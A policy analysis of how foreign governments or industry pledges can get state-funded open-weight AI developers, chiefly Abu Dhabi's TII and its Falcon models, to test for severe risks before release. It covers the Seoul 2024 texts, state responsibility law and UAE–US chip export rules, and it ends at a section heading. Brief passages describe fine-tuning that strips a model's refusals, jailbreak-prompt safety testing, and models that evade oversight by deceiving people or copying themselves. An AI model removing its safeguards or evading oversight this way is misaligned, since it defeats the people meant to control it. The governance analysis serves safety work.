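# Reaching state-funded open AI developers through their governments

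## State-funded open models and two ways of reaching their makers

Private companies build most of the best-known AI models, but governments own or fund some developers. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon language models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. South Korea's government runs a programme to produce national models. These state-funded developers often publish their models for anyone to download.

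An outsider, such as a foreign government, may want a state-funded developer to test its models for severe risks before publishing them. The outsider can seek an agreement with the developer's home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is headquartered. Or it can go to the developer directly, through the industry forums and voluntary pledges in which AI companies settle their safety practices.

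### Why restraint has to come before release

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, considers "open-weight" more accurate for most of them, because their developers do not release the training code and data. A fully open model, such as Apertus, comes with both.

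A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

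Safeguards do not last well either. Users can remove a downloaded model's training to refuse harmful requests by retraining it on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data had this effect.

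So the developer has to do the important work before releasing the model. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can block malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. It can give outside auditors full access, or release the model to progressively larger groups. It can fine-tune its own model for harm to see how capable the result is, as OpenAI did with the open-weight models it published in 2025. It can also decide not to publish. Tse and colleagues argue that the warning level that triggers extra caution should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because little can be done to reduce the risk after release.

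It is unsettled who makes that decision and by what rule. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), government bodies have acknowledged that restricting the public release of frontier open-weight models is one of the strongest safeguards available, but there is no clear mechanism for doing so. An agreement with a developer's home government, or a pledge by the developer, would have to provide one.

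Many open models need no such restraint. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of opening models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk. Open weights let people adapt a model to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and do research without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. Governments that fund open models generally want some of these benefits. Tse and colleagues therefore confine their framework to open models close to the frontier. But the frontier moves quickly. In early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so a developer can trail the leaders and still publish a model that would have counted as frontier AI not long before.

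### Four kinds of state-funded developer

Governments hold these developers on leashes of very different lengths.

TII's parent body, Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, is a government agency within the public administration, and its founding law sets out how the government controls it. Under Law No. 14 of 2020 (Government of Abu Dhabi, *The Official Gazette*, 2020), the chairman of the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, appoints the research council's board and secretary-general. The board must send its strategic plans, annual budget and organisational structure to the Executive Council for approval. The research council reports every three months, or whenever the Executive Council asks, and the Executive Council can add to its functions, remove them or transfer them. The crown prince signed the appointment of the first board's chairman, who was one of his sons.

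TII is a state-owned company, at least in form. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* calls it the "applied research arm" of the research council, and the licence for its Falcon 2 11B model gives its legal form as "Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", a limited company with a single owner. The 2020 law lets the research council set up companies and laboratories but does not mention TII, so the government controls the institute through the council's budget, plans and board. That control is still fairly direct, but it belongs to the government of the emirate, while the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes the country's commitments abroad.

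Governments have less control over public universities. The Swiss state funds most of the work of the universities behind Apertus and sets their broad goals, but the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research. A minister can argue for a smaller budget in the next funding period, but would find it much harder to order a research group to hold back a finished model.

The last kind is the grant-funded consortium. In OpenEuroLLM, universities, companies and computing centres from several European countries build models with European Union money. The funder can write conditions into the grant agreement and withhold payment from members that ignore them. However, it cannot run the members, and its influence fades once it has paid the last instalment. The consortium also has several home governments instead of one.

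### What each instrument binds

Governments and developers can record a promise about testing or release in several kinds of document. The differences between these documents matter most when someone breaks the promise.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; the governments that join make a political promise | Criticism and loss of standing |
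| Treaty | The states that are parties to it | Legal claims by other states |
| Bilateral technology deal | The two governments, legally or only politically, depending on the text | One side holds back chips or export licences, the other investment |
| Domestic law | Developers within the country's jurisdiction | Fines, orders or other penalties under that law |
| Funding contract | The developer and the body that pays it | Withheld payments, repayment, no further grants |
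| Company pledge | Nobody in law; the developers that sign make a public promise | Bad publicity, perhaps trouble with other signatories |

The line between a declaration and a treaty is less clear than the table suggests. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works to codify international law, has been studying the question since 2023. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the Commission's drafting committee's provisional definition of a non-binding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The participants' common intention determines whether a text is binding. A text titled "memorandum of understanding" may still be binding, and a clause denying legal force normally settles the matter but can fail if other provisions contradict it. Non-binding texts can also have legal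 uses, for instance as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. The draft covers agreements by ministries, agencies and territorial units as well as by states, but it leaves out private entities and so does not cover pledges by private companies.

Declarations and treaties don't normally commit developers directly. The government has to turn its promise into an instruction, a law or a condition of funding, and it can easily fail to do so. A company pledge commits the developer but not its government, even if governments organised the signing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are the companies' own rules for managing risk as their models grow more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

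### When a developer's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the usual starting point for deciding whether other countries can hold a government responsible when a developer it funds publishes a dangerous model. Article 2 requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it breach one of the state's international obligations.

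Three of the articles on attribution are relevant. Article 4 covers state organs at every level, including those of a territorial unit, so a decision by Abu Dhabi's Executive Council counts as an act of the UAE. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while they are exercising it. Training a language model would not usually count as exercising that authority. Article 8 covers anyone who carries out the conduct at issue on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

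State ownership and funding do not by themselves meet the Article 8 test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels in Nicaragua were not enough to attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal ruled similarly in 1987 over property that an Iranian state-owned oil company had seized, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, a Falcon release would be the UAE's act if the government had ordered that release, but probably not if it had only paid for the laboratory. The link to the state is weaker still for a university or a consortium.

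All this has little practical effect unless the state has an obligation to breach. In its draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) strictly separated the rules that place duties on states from the rules on what follows when a state violates one, and the articles contain only the second kind. Article 13 adds that the obligation must already bind the state when the act occurs. If a government has signed only a political declaration on AI safety, a release that ignores the declaration breaches no legal obligation under it, so the law of responsibility does not apply to that breach, however closely the government controls the developer.

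A treaty could avoid much of the difficulty over attribution by requiring each state to prevent dangerous releases from its territory. A state would then be in breach for its own failure to act, whoever had built the model. Under Article 32, it could not excuse itself by pointing to its domestic law, such as a constitutional guarantee of free research. But the remedies would come late. A state in breach must stop a continuing wrong and make full reparation, first by restoring the earlier situation. Article 35 drops the duty to restore where restoration is materially impossible, as it is once thousands of people hold copies of the weights, which leaves compensation and apology.

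### The case for each route

The argument for going through governments is that a government can tell its own developer what to do and stop funding it if it refuses, while an industry forum can do neither. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the Executive Council can include a test in the plan it approves for TII's parent council before anyone trains the model, without having to persuade TII that the test is worthwhile. Governments also want things from one another, such as chips and trade, so outsiders have bargaining power with a government that they lack with a laboratory. A government may know more about the threat, too. In discussing the theft of weights, Bengio and colleagues note that developers have no access to the classified intelligence that governments hold.

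The weak point of going through a government is that it may see little gain in slowing down a model it paid for. It usually wants people to use the model, for prestige or independence from foreign suppliers. It also has much less power over universities and consortia than the Abu Dhabi example would suggest.

Company forums have the technical knowledge to judge whether a release is safe, which depends on details such as which data the developer removed and how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Most people who can judge these details work for developers or alongside them, and bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, bring them together. The framework by Tse and colleagues shows what direct contact can produce. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, after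 workshops in Paris and Shanghai. It reviews the usual safety measures at each stage, identifies those that assume the developer still controls the model, and proposes substitutes for open release. Diplomats would have struggled to write it, and the two organisations did not have to wait for a summit to do so.

But neither Z.AI nor anyone else has to follow the framework. Voluntary rules rely on reputation and commercial interest, and commercial interest presumably matters less to a developer that depends on public money than to one that depends on customers. A government can also combine the two routes by copying a forum's rules into a funding contract, and for most state-funded developers the practical issue is whether any government has done so.

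### Four questions for each case

Signatures are easy to count, and they are a poor guide to how far either route has reached a developer. Four questions get closer.

1. Did the government accept a commitment? Here the exact text and the exact signatory matter. The UAE, for example, did not sign the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, as people often assume. It joined a ministers' statement a day later, and TII itself signed the companies' pledge.

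2. Does the commitment cover this developer and its releases? A text on frontier AI may not touch a mid-sized national model, and one on the security of imported chips may have no bearing on the publication of weights.

3. Can the government enforce it? This depends on the kind of developer, and on whether the government has a usable lever before release, such as a budget to approve or a licence to refuse.

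4. Did testing or release practice change? The best evidence is something the developer did differently afterwards, for instance a safety test that it ran and published before an upload, a delay, or a model that it kept back. A new policy document is weaker evidence. Timing alone proves little too, since a developer may have planned the change anyway or copied it from a competitor.

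## The Technology Innovation Institute and the Seoul agreements of 2024

The Seoul agreements reached the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) both directly and through its government. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, TII joined a group of companies that promised to publish rules for handling severe risks. The next day its home government, the UAE, joined a ministers' statement on how governments should oversee the most advanced models.

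### The institute and its models

TII does the applied research for Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. *Khalifa Bin Zayed Issues Law Establishing Advanced Technology Research Council* (Hashmi, 2020) described the council as "an independent legal entity", which refers to its legal capacity to act in its own name. The council still answers politically to the emirate's Executive Council.

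The research council's two other arms are ASPIRE, which organises research challenges, and VentureOne, which builds businesses. According to ATRC's *Our Structure*, VentureOne helps earn money from the intellectual property that TII's research centres produce. The council may also attract outside investment, according to ASPIRE's summary of the 2020 law. So although TII is funded mainly by public money, its parent also has a commercial interest in its models.

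TII has published Falcon models since 2023.

| Released | Model | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Falcon, first series | 7, 40 and 180 billion | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, for the two smaller models; TII's own licence for the largest |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | TII's own, adapted from Apache 2.0 |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | Up to 10 billion | TII's own |
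| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | Up to 34 billion | TII's own |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R and Falcon-H1 Arabic | 7 billion; 3, 7 and 34 billion | TII's own |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | None stated at launch |

TII's own licences let people use and modify the models, including commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy. The policy gives TII grounds to complain about misuse, but it has no way to see what people do with a downloaded copy.

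TII's models have become smaller since 2023, and it presents this as a strength. In November 2026 its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, said that Falcon had shown that advanced AI does not necessarily need vast computing resources (Al Bayan, *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). The newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, is meant to understand the Emirati dialect and culture. Al Bayan's launch report, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), gives its score as 84.83 per cent on a test of everyday Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, higher than any other open model in the comparison. TII offered it through its Falcon Chat service and launched two specialised models at the same time, one for transcribing speech and one for reading Arabic documents.

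TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told Computer Weekly that openness was "central to building AI that delivers national and global value". The research council's profile on the website of the STS forum, an international science conference, states more bluntly that "capability is sovereignty". Asking TII to hold back a model therefore means asking Abu Dhabi to give up some of what it is paying for.

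### Three texts and their signatories

The summit produced several documents with similar names, so it is easy to credit the UAE with the wrong one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) even puts the Declaration and the ministers' statement on one page, under the Declaration's title.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | UAE | TII |
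|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | No | Not applicable |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union | Yes | Not applicable |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not applicable | Yes |

The ten countries behind the Declaration were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten also joined the Ministerial Statement, along with 17 others, including Saudi Arabia, India, Switzerland and the UAE.

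The UAE did not join the Declaration, so it was not among the governments whose leaders formally took note of the company pledge and attached a statement of intent on safety research. A network of AI safety institutes later grew out of that statement, and the UAE was not a founding member. However, the Declaration contains little on the oversight of particular models. The Ministerial Statement, which the UAE did accept, covers this in much more detail and so matters more for Falcon.

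The company pledge is a separate document, arranged by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* named TII second among the new signatories, after the Chinese developer Zhipu. G42, another Emirati developer, also signed. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

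### What the UAE accepted

Paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement matters most for a government with its own developer. In it, the ministers "recognize" three roles for governments.

1. They establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. The paragraph covers models that are "commercially or publicly available", so it takes in open-weight releases.

2. They promote "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks.

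3. They work with companies, researchers and others to identify thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards.

The following paragraphs give examples of severe risk, such as a model that might meaningfully help a terrorist group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, or one that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers "plan to" share good practice and test data through their safety institutes or "other relevant institutions", which could cover institutions in countries such as the UAE.

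This is a fair description of what a responsible government would do, but the governments only recognise a role, without promising to perform it. Paragraph 1.2 sets no deadline and does not require governments to report on what they have done. The only date in this part of the agreement concerns the thresholds, for which the ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* generously described this ambition as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

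The UAE endorsed the idea that a model's home country should make sure someone outside the developer tests the model. A foreign diplomat can cite that endorsement to start a conversation with Emirati officials, but it gives the diplomat no right to insist on anything.

### What TII accepted

The company pledge is more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces its eight clauses. The signatories agreed to show how they were meeting them by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit.

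Clause I commits a signatory to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment must consider foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work. Clause II commits the signatory to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close its models come to them. Clause III covers the safeguards that keep a model below the thresholds. Clause IV covers what happens if those safeguards fail, and in the extreme case the signatory will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining clauses cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility for the work, publication, and the role of outsiders.

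The pledge has no separate provisions for open weights, but several clauses are more demanding for a developer that publishes them. Foreseeable misuse of an open model includes retraining it to remove its refusals, so a serious assessment under clause I would have to cover the retrained model too. And because TII cannot recall a release, it has to apply clause IV before uploading the weights.

TII may not have seen the pledge this way. In the British announcement of the signing, Aaraj spoke of keeping safety at the core of the technology and, in the next sentence, described TII as "committed to open source its large language models". TII can keep both commitments as long as every model stays below the thresholds, but it would have to break one of them if a model crossed the thresholds.

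### When the home government owns the developer

The pledge gives a signatory's home government several roles. The developer's risk assessment can draw on the government's evaluations. The government contributes to the thresholds "as appropriate", and these should "align with relevant international agreements" to which it is a party. The developer should also share with the government details that are too sensitive to publish.

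The last provision is the clearest link between the two routes, because it lets a state's promise shape a company's rules. At present it has little effect. The Ministerial Statement is a political declaration, so it is doubtful whether the UAE is a "party" to it in the clause's sense. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons certainly count, and the UAE belongs to both. They would support a threshold based on help with making such weapons, but they were written long before language models and do not specify how much help is too much. Agreed thresholds like those the ministers hoped to propose before Paris would have filled that gap.

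The other provisions are written as if the government and the developer were separate parties with different interests. Bringing in the home government adds an outsider when the developer is a private company such as Anthropic, but TII's home government is part of the same state that pays for its models.

This has advantages. A private company may resist an official who wants to see its training data, or go to court. TII could hardly refuse if the Executive Council put a test in its parent's plan or ordered a delay.

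The drawback is that the owner, the research council ATRC, would be judging its own product. ATRC says it defines Abu Dhabi's research strategy, directs investment and is responsible for "driving policy and regulation". It also lists the Falcon series first among its achievements and says the models outperformed Meta's. An ATRC official who stopped a Falcon release would be stopping one of the council's main successes. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission largely because of a similar conflict, since the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

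TII's owner and overseer are formally separate, because TII belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi and the home government in the pledge is the federal one. But Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed leads both, as ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary-general, is also the president's adviser on strategic research and advanced technology. A federal official would have to be unusually independent to overrule them.

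A better arrangement would use an evaluator outside the Emirati state, such as a foreign AI safety institute or a private testing organisation. Both texts allow for such an evaluator, but neither requires TII to use one. The ministers wanted evaluations that were "credible" as well as external, and clause I of the pledge mentions independent third parties, but clause VIII only requires a signatory to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

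### Whether Falcon counts as frontier AI

All eight clauses apply only to frontier AI. The pledge defines this as general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of work and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

In 2023 TII was arguably working near that level. Falcon 180B was one of the largest openly released models, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compared TII's models with PaLM, one of Google's biggest. By the time TII signed the pledge, its newest model had 11 billion parameters. TII's later models have competed with small and medium-sized models, although MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* suggested that the 11-billion-parameter model could rival large technology companies' products.

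Test results support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) lists an accuracy of 0.44 for the largest Falcon 3 model, against 0.52 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and 0.57 for a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Llama and Qwen models are also open, so these figures don't compare Falcon with the leading closed models.

The best recent evidence is *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), TII's technical report on a model trained to reason through problems at length. Falcon-H1R is very good at mathematics for its size. It solved 88.1 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American competition for strong school students, more than any of the seven models it was compared with, though the largest of those had only 47 billion parameters. It scored 4.9 per cent on a set of difficult command-line tasks, about half the score of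 the smaller of OpenAI's two open models from 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 11.1 per cent. Chaabane and colleagues claim that the model is efficient, but not that it matches the best in the world.

So none of the Falcon models TII has released since signing appears to meet the definition. The speech and document models also fall outside it because they are not general-purpose. On a literal reading, the pledge has not required TII to do a risk assessment for any of these Falcon models.

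It is less clear whether TII still had to publish a safety framework, since a developer without a frontier model arguably has nothing to write about. But the British government announced that the companies would "each" publish one, and made no exception for those behind the leaders. Several clauses also make sense only if a company starts early. A developer cannot monitor how close it is to a threshold that it has not set, and clause I covers training as well as release. Other signatories with no obvious claim to the world's best model, including G42, did publish frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a sample "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". A framework for TII could be short, perhaps a few capability levels and a promise to carry out fuller tests once a model reached them.

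A deeper problem is that the definition depends on how a model compares with the leading ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. But as the leading models improve, it can fall outside the definition, and the pledge then no longer covers it.

Falcon-H1R shows how quickly this can happen, at least in mathematics. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a week before the Seoul summit, solved about 12 per cent of the problems in the same 2024 competition, by OpenAI's later count. Less than two years later, a downloadable Falcon model with 7 billion parameters solved seven times as many. Falcon-H1R is not better than GPT-4o at everything, and skill at competition mathematics is not a threat, but dangerous skills could spread to small models in a similar way. A developer that always stayed a year or two behind would never have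 to test for them under the pledge.

The Ministerial Statement has nearly the same gap. Its provisions on risk frameworks, external evaluations and thresholds concern frontier models, a term it does not define. Paragraph 1.1 also covers "current" models, but there the ministers only encourage developers to assess and reduce harmful effects. If Falcon is not frontier AI, the specific parts of both texts do not apply to it, and the government route cannot make up for the weakness of the company route.

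### What changed afterwards

TII had not published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without one, including TII and the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia had published its framework by the time METR updated the list in December, but TII was still missing one, as were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. TII may have published a framework since then, but neither its Falcon-H1R report of January 2026 nor the announcement of Falcon-Emirati in October mentions one.

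State ownership does not explain this on its own, since most of the companies on the December list are private. The common factor seems to be that missing the deadline had little consequence for them. A voluntary pledge relies on people noticing when a company breaks it, and few people are watching TII. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, checked how well eight developers were carrying out the Seoul pledge, including DeepSeek and Alibaba but not TII.

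A missing policy document would matter less if TII were testing its models for severe risks anyway. The Falcon-H1R report does contain a large safety evaluation. The researchers gave the model 81,970 prompts from public collections of harmful requests and of tricks for getting around refusals. Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, then judged the safety of the model's written reasoning and final answer, first separately and then together. Weighted by the size of each collection, the share rated safe was 98.19 per cent for final answers but only 92.60 per cent for reasoning.

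Chaabane and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model may have to reason about a harmful request to identify why it should refuse. They suggest that organisations using the model could show people only the final answers. This is sensible advice for a company running a chatbot, but it doesn't prevent someone who has downloaded the model from reading everything it writes.

Results also varied between sets of prompts. On a set of 50 that people had designed to break through a model's refusals, one answer in ten was unsafe. The high overall score comes mostly from two much larger sets, which together supplied more than four-fifths of the prompts.

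More importantly, this kind of test measures whether a model refuses, but someone can retrain an open model not to refuse, so the question is what it could do then. To find out, TII would itself have to fine-tune the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with its open models, and then test it on tasks related to weapons or hacking. The Falcon-H1R report includes no such test and sets no threshold at which TII would have held the model back. It gives a score of 61.3 per cent on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but as a measure of reasoning ability, not of risk.

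Falcon-H1R would probably have passed a severe-risk test, since larger open models were already available and several of them did better on the same science questions. TII may have thought such a test pointless. But that is a judgement about risk, and a safety framework is meant to show outsiders how a developer makes such judgements and when it would decide differently. The refusal tests can't be credited to the Seoul agreements, because developers were already running such tests before the summit.

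Abu Dhabi reorganised part of its AI administration around the time of the Paris summit. On 12 February 2025 Sheikh Mohamed, as ruler of the emirate, reconstituted the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which he had set up in January 2024. *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes the council's role in regulating AI and developing policy for the emirate. The council could in principle check TII's releases, and it would be a better choice than the agency that runs TII. But the summary connects the change with investment, research and Abu Dhabi's wish to lead in AI, and does not mention Seoul, frontier models or external testing.

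Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the federal government has acted on paragraph 1.2. It may have discussed testing with TII in private, and the Ministerial Statement did not require it to tell anyone. The statement also gave the UAE little reason to act, because it attached no reward or penalty to paragraph 1.2. Access to advanced chips, which the UAE badly wanted, did not depend on following the paragraph.

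## The UAE–US AI partnership of 2025 and the export rule of 2026

The United States controls the export of the chips that the UAE needs for large-scale AI, which gives it far more influence there than the Seoul texts gave anyone. In May 2025 the two governments made a technology deal that trades American chips for Emirati investment and security commitments. In July 2026 the US government issued an export rule listing who in the UAE can receive the chips without a licence. TII is not on the list. Neither the rule nor anything the governments have published about the deal limits which models an Emirati developer may release.

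### What the two governments agreed

The governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Its centrepiece is a campus of data centres in the emirate with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. The campus was the largest AI project announced by then.

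G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers will be able to use its computing power. The two governments also agreed to improve these providers' checks on their customers.

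According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised in return to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. This would support a ten-year plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology to users whom Washington had not accepted. The main worry was China, and Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* noted that the UAE's Chinese ties had limited its access to American chips under President Biden.

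Unnamed sources had also told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department gave a figure.

### How much of the agreement is public

Neither government appears to have published the full agreement. The only official text is the *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), four short paragraphs that the U.S. Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs both posted. In it, the governments establish the partnership, describe the campus, agree to make Emirati investment in the United States easier, and promise to form a working group within 30 days.

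The deal must include more than this, because the framework contains neither the promise to match data centres nor the promise to align national security regulations. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) pointed out at the time that nobody outside the talks knew whether the deal would restrict who could use the chips, or for what. Ten months later the State Department was still referring to "jointly agreed security and governance requirements" for G42 without listing them. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the deal is legally binding.

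The public statements contain a few phrases that sound like AI safety. The framework mentions "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", which concerns data centres. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, promised "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI" but did not explain how anyone would check that an AI model was safe. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* comes closest when it refers to "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". But securing a model normally means preventing the theft of its weights, which is not a concern for a developer that publishes them.

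None of these texts calls for developers to test their models, sets a level of danger that a model must not reach, or mentions the release of weights. An unpublished clause might, but that seems unlikely because officials on both sides have been eager to advertise the deal's safeguards, and the ones they describe are almost all about chips.

### From the agreement to the export rule

The UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 14 January 2026, joining a wider US State Department programme to secure the supply chains behind AI, including chips and critical minerals. Other members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. At the programme's second summit, in June 2026, the UAE and 35 other countries joined a statement on AI opportunities. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) names the companies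 in the Emirati delegation as G42, its affiliate Core42, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but does not mention TII.

The framework's working group, due within 30 days, held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. The UAE's minister of investment and the US under secretary of state for economic affairs chaired it. UAE Preferred, a website that promotes economic ties between the two countries, reproduced the State Department's account. The group exists to align the two countries on export controls, investment screening and other ways of protecting technology. Officials attended from the Commerce Department, which houses the US government's centre for testing AI models, but the account includes nothing about model testing.

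According to the account, American officials called their commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips, provided the UAE could demonstrate "security compliance". Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". A request to hold back a Falcon model would conflict with that reservation.

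In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador confirmed that the first Nvidia chips had arrived. By then G42 had agreed to let American officials see who was using its chips. When the US government relaxed its export controls in July, it cited the UAE's commitment to effective controls of its own. So chip access does give the US leverage over Emirati bodies, at least on preventing chip diversion, which is what the US has used it for.

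### How the July 2026 rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, put the rule into effect on 10 July 2026. It published the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

The Bureau sorts countries into groups, which affect what goods exporters can send there without a licence. The UAE used to be in group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns over missile technology. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in that group. The rule moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, which gets much more favourable treatment.

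This move alone would have opened the UAE to chip exports generally, because the Bureau was enforcing the licence requirement only for certain D groups and for companies headquartered in China and some other countries. The Bureau therefore kept a special requirement for the UAE and made an exception for approved entities. An exporter needs no licence if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are approved, so a single unapproved user brings the requirement back. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, emphasises the words "and all".

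The rule treats possible recipients as follows.

1. Government agencies of the UAE, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, have approval with no end date. State-owned corporations do not share in it, and neither do the agencies' contractors or grantees.

2. G42 and Core42 have approval until 6 April 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. The Bureau expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), from another law firm, points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means.

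3. Eight American companies have approval along with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

4. Anyone else in the UAE can ask the Bureau for approval. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Without approval, an exporter can still apply for a licence in the ordinary way. The Bureau has said that it will look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

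American restrictions on dangerous uses still apply after approval. For example, an exporter still needs a licence if it knows that a buyer will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company that will put it to military-intelligence use. This requirement depends on who the model is for and how that customer will use it, not on whether the developer will publish it.

In November 2026 the Bureau rescinded a worldwide licence requirement left over from the Biden administration, on which it had based the UAE requirement for the most powerful chips. The UAE list presumably still applies, because the Bureau described the new restrictions it introduced at the same time as additional to "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors".

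### One order from four buyers

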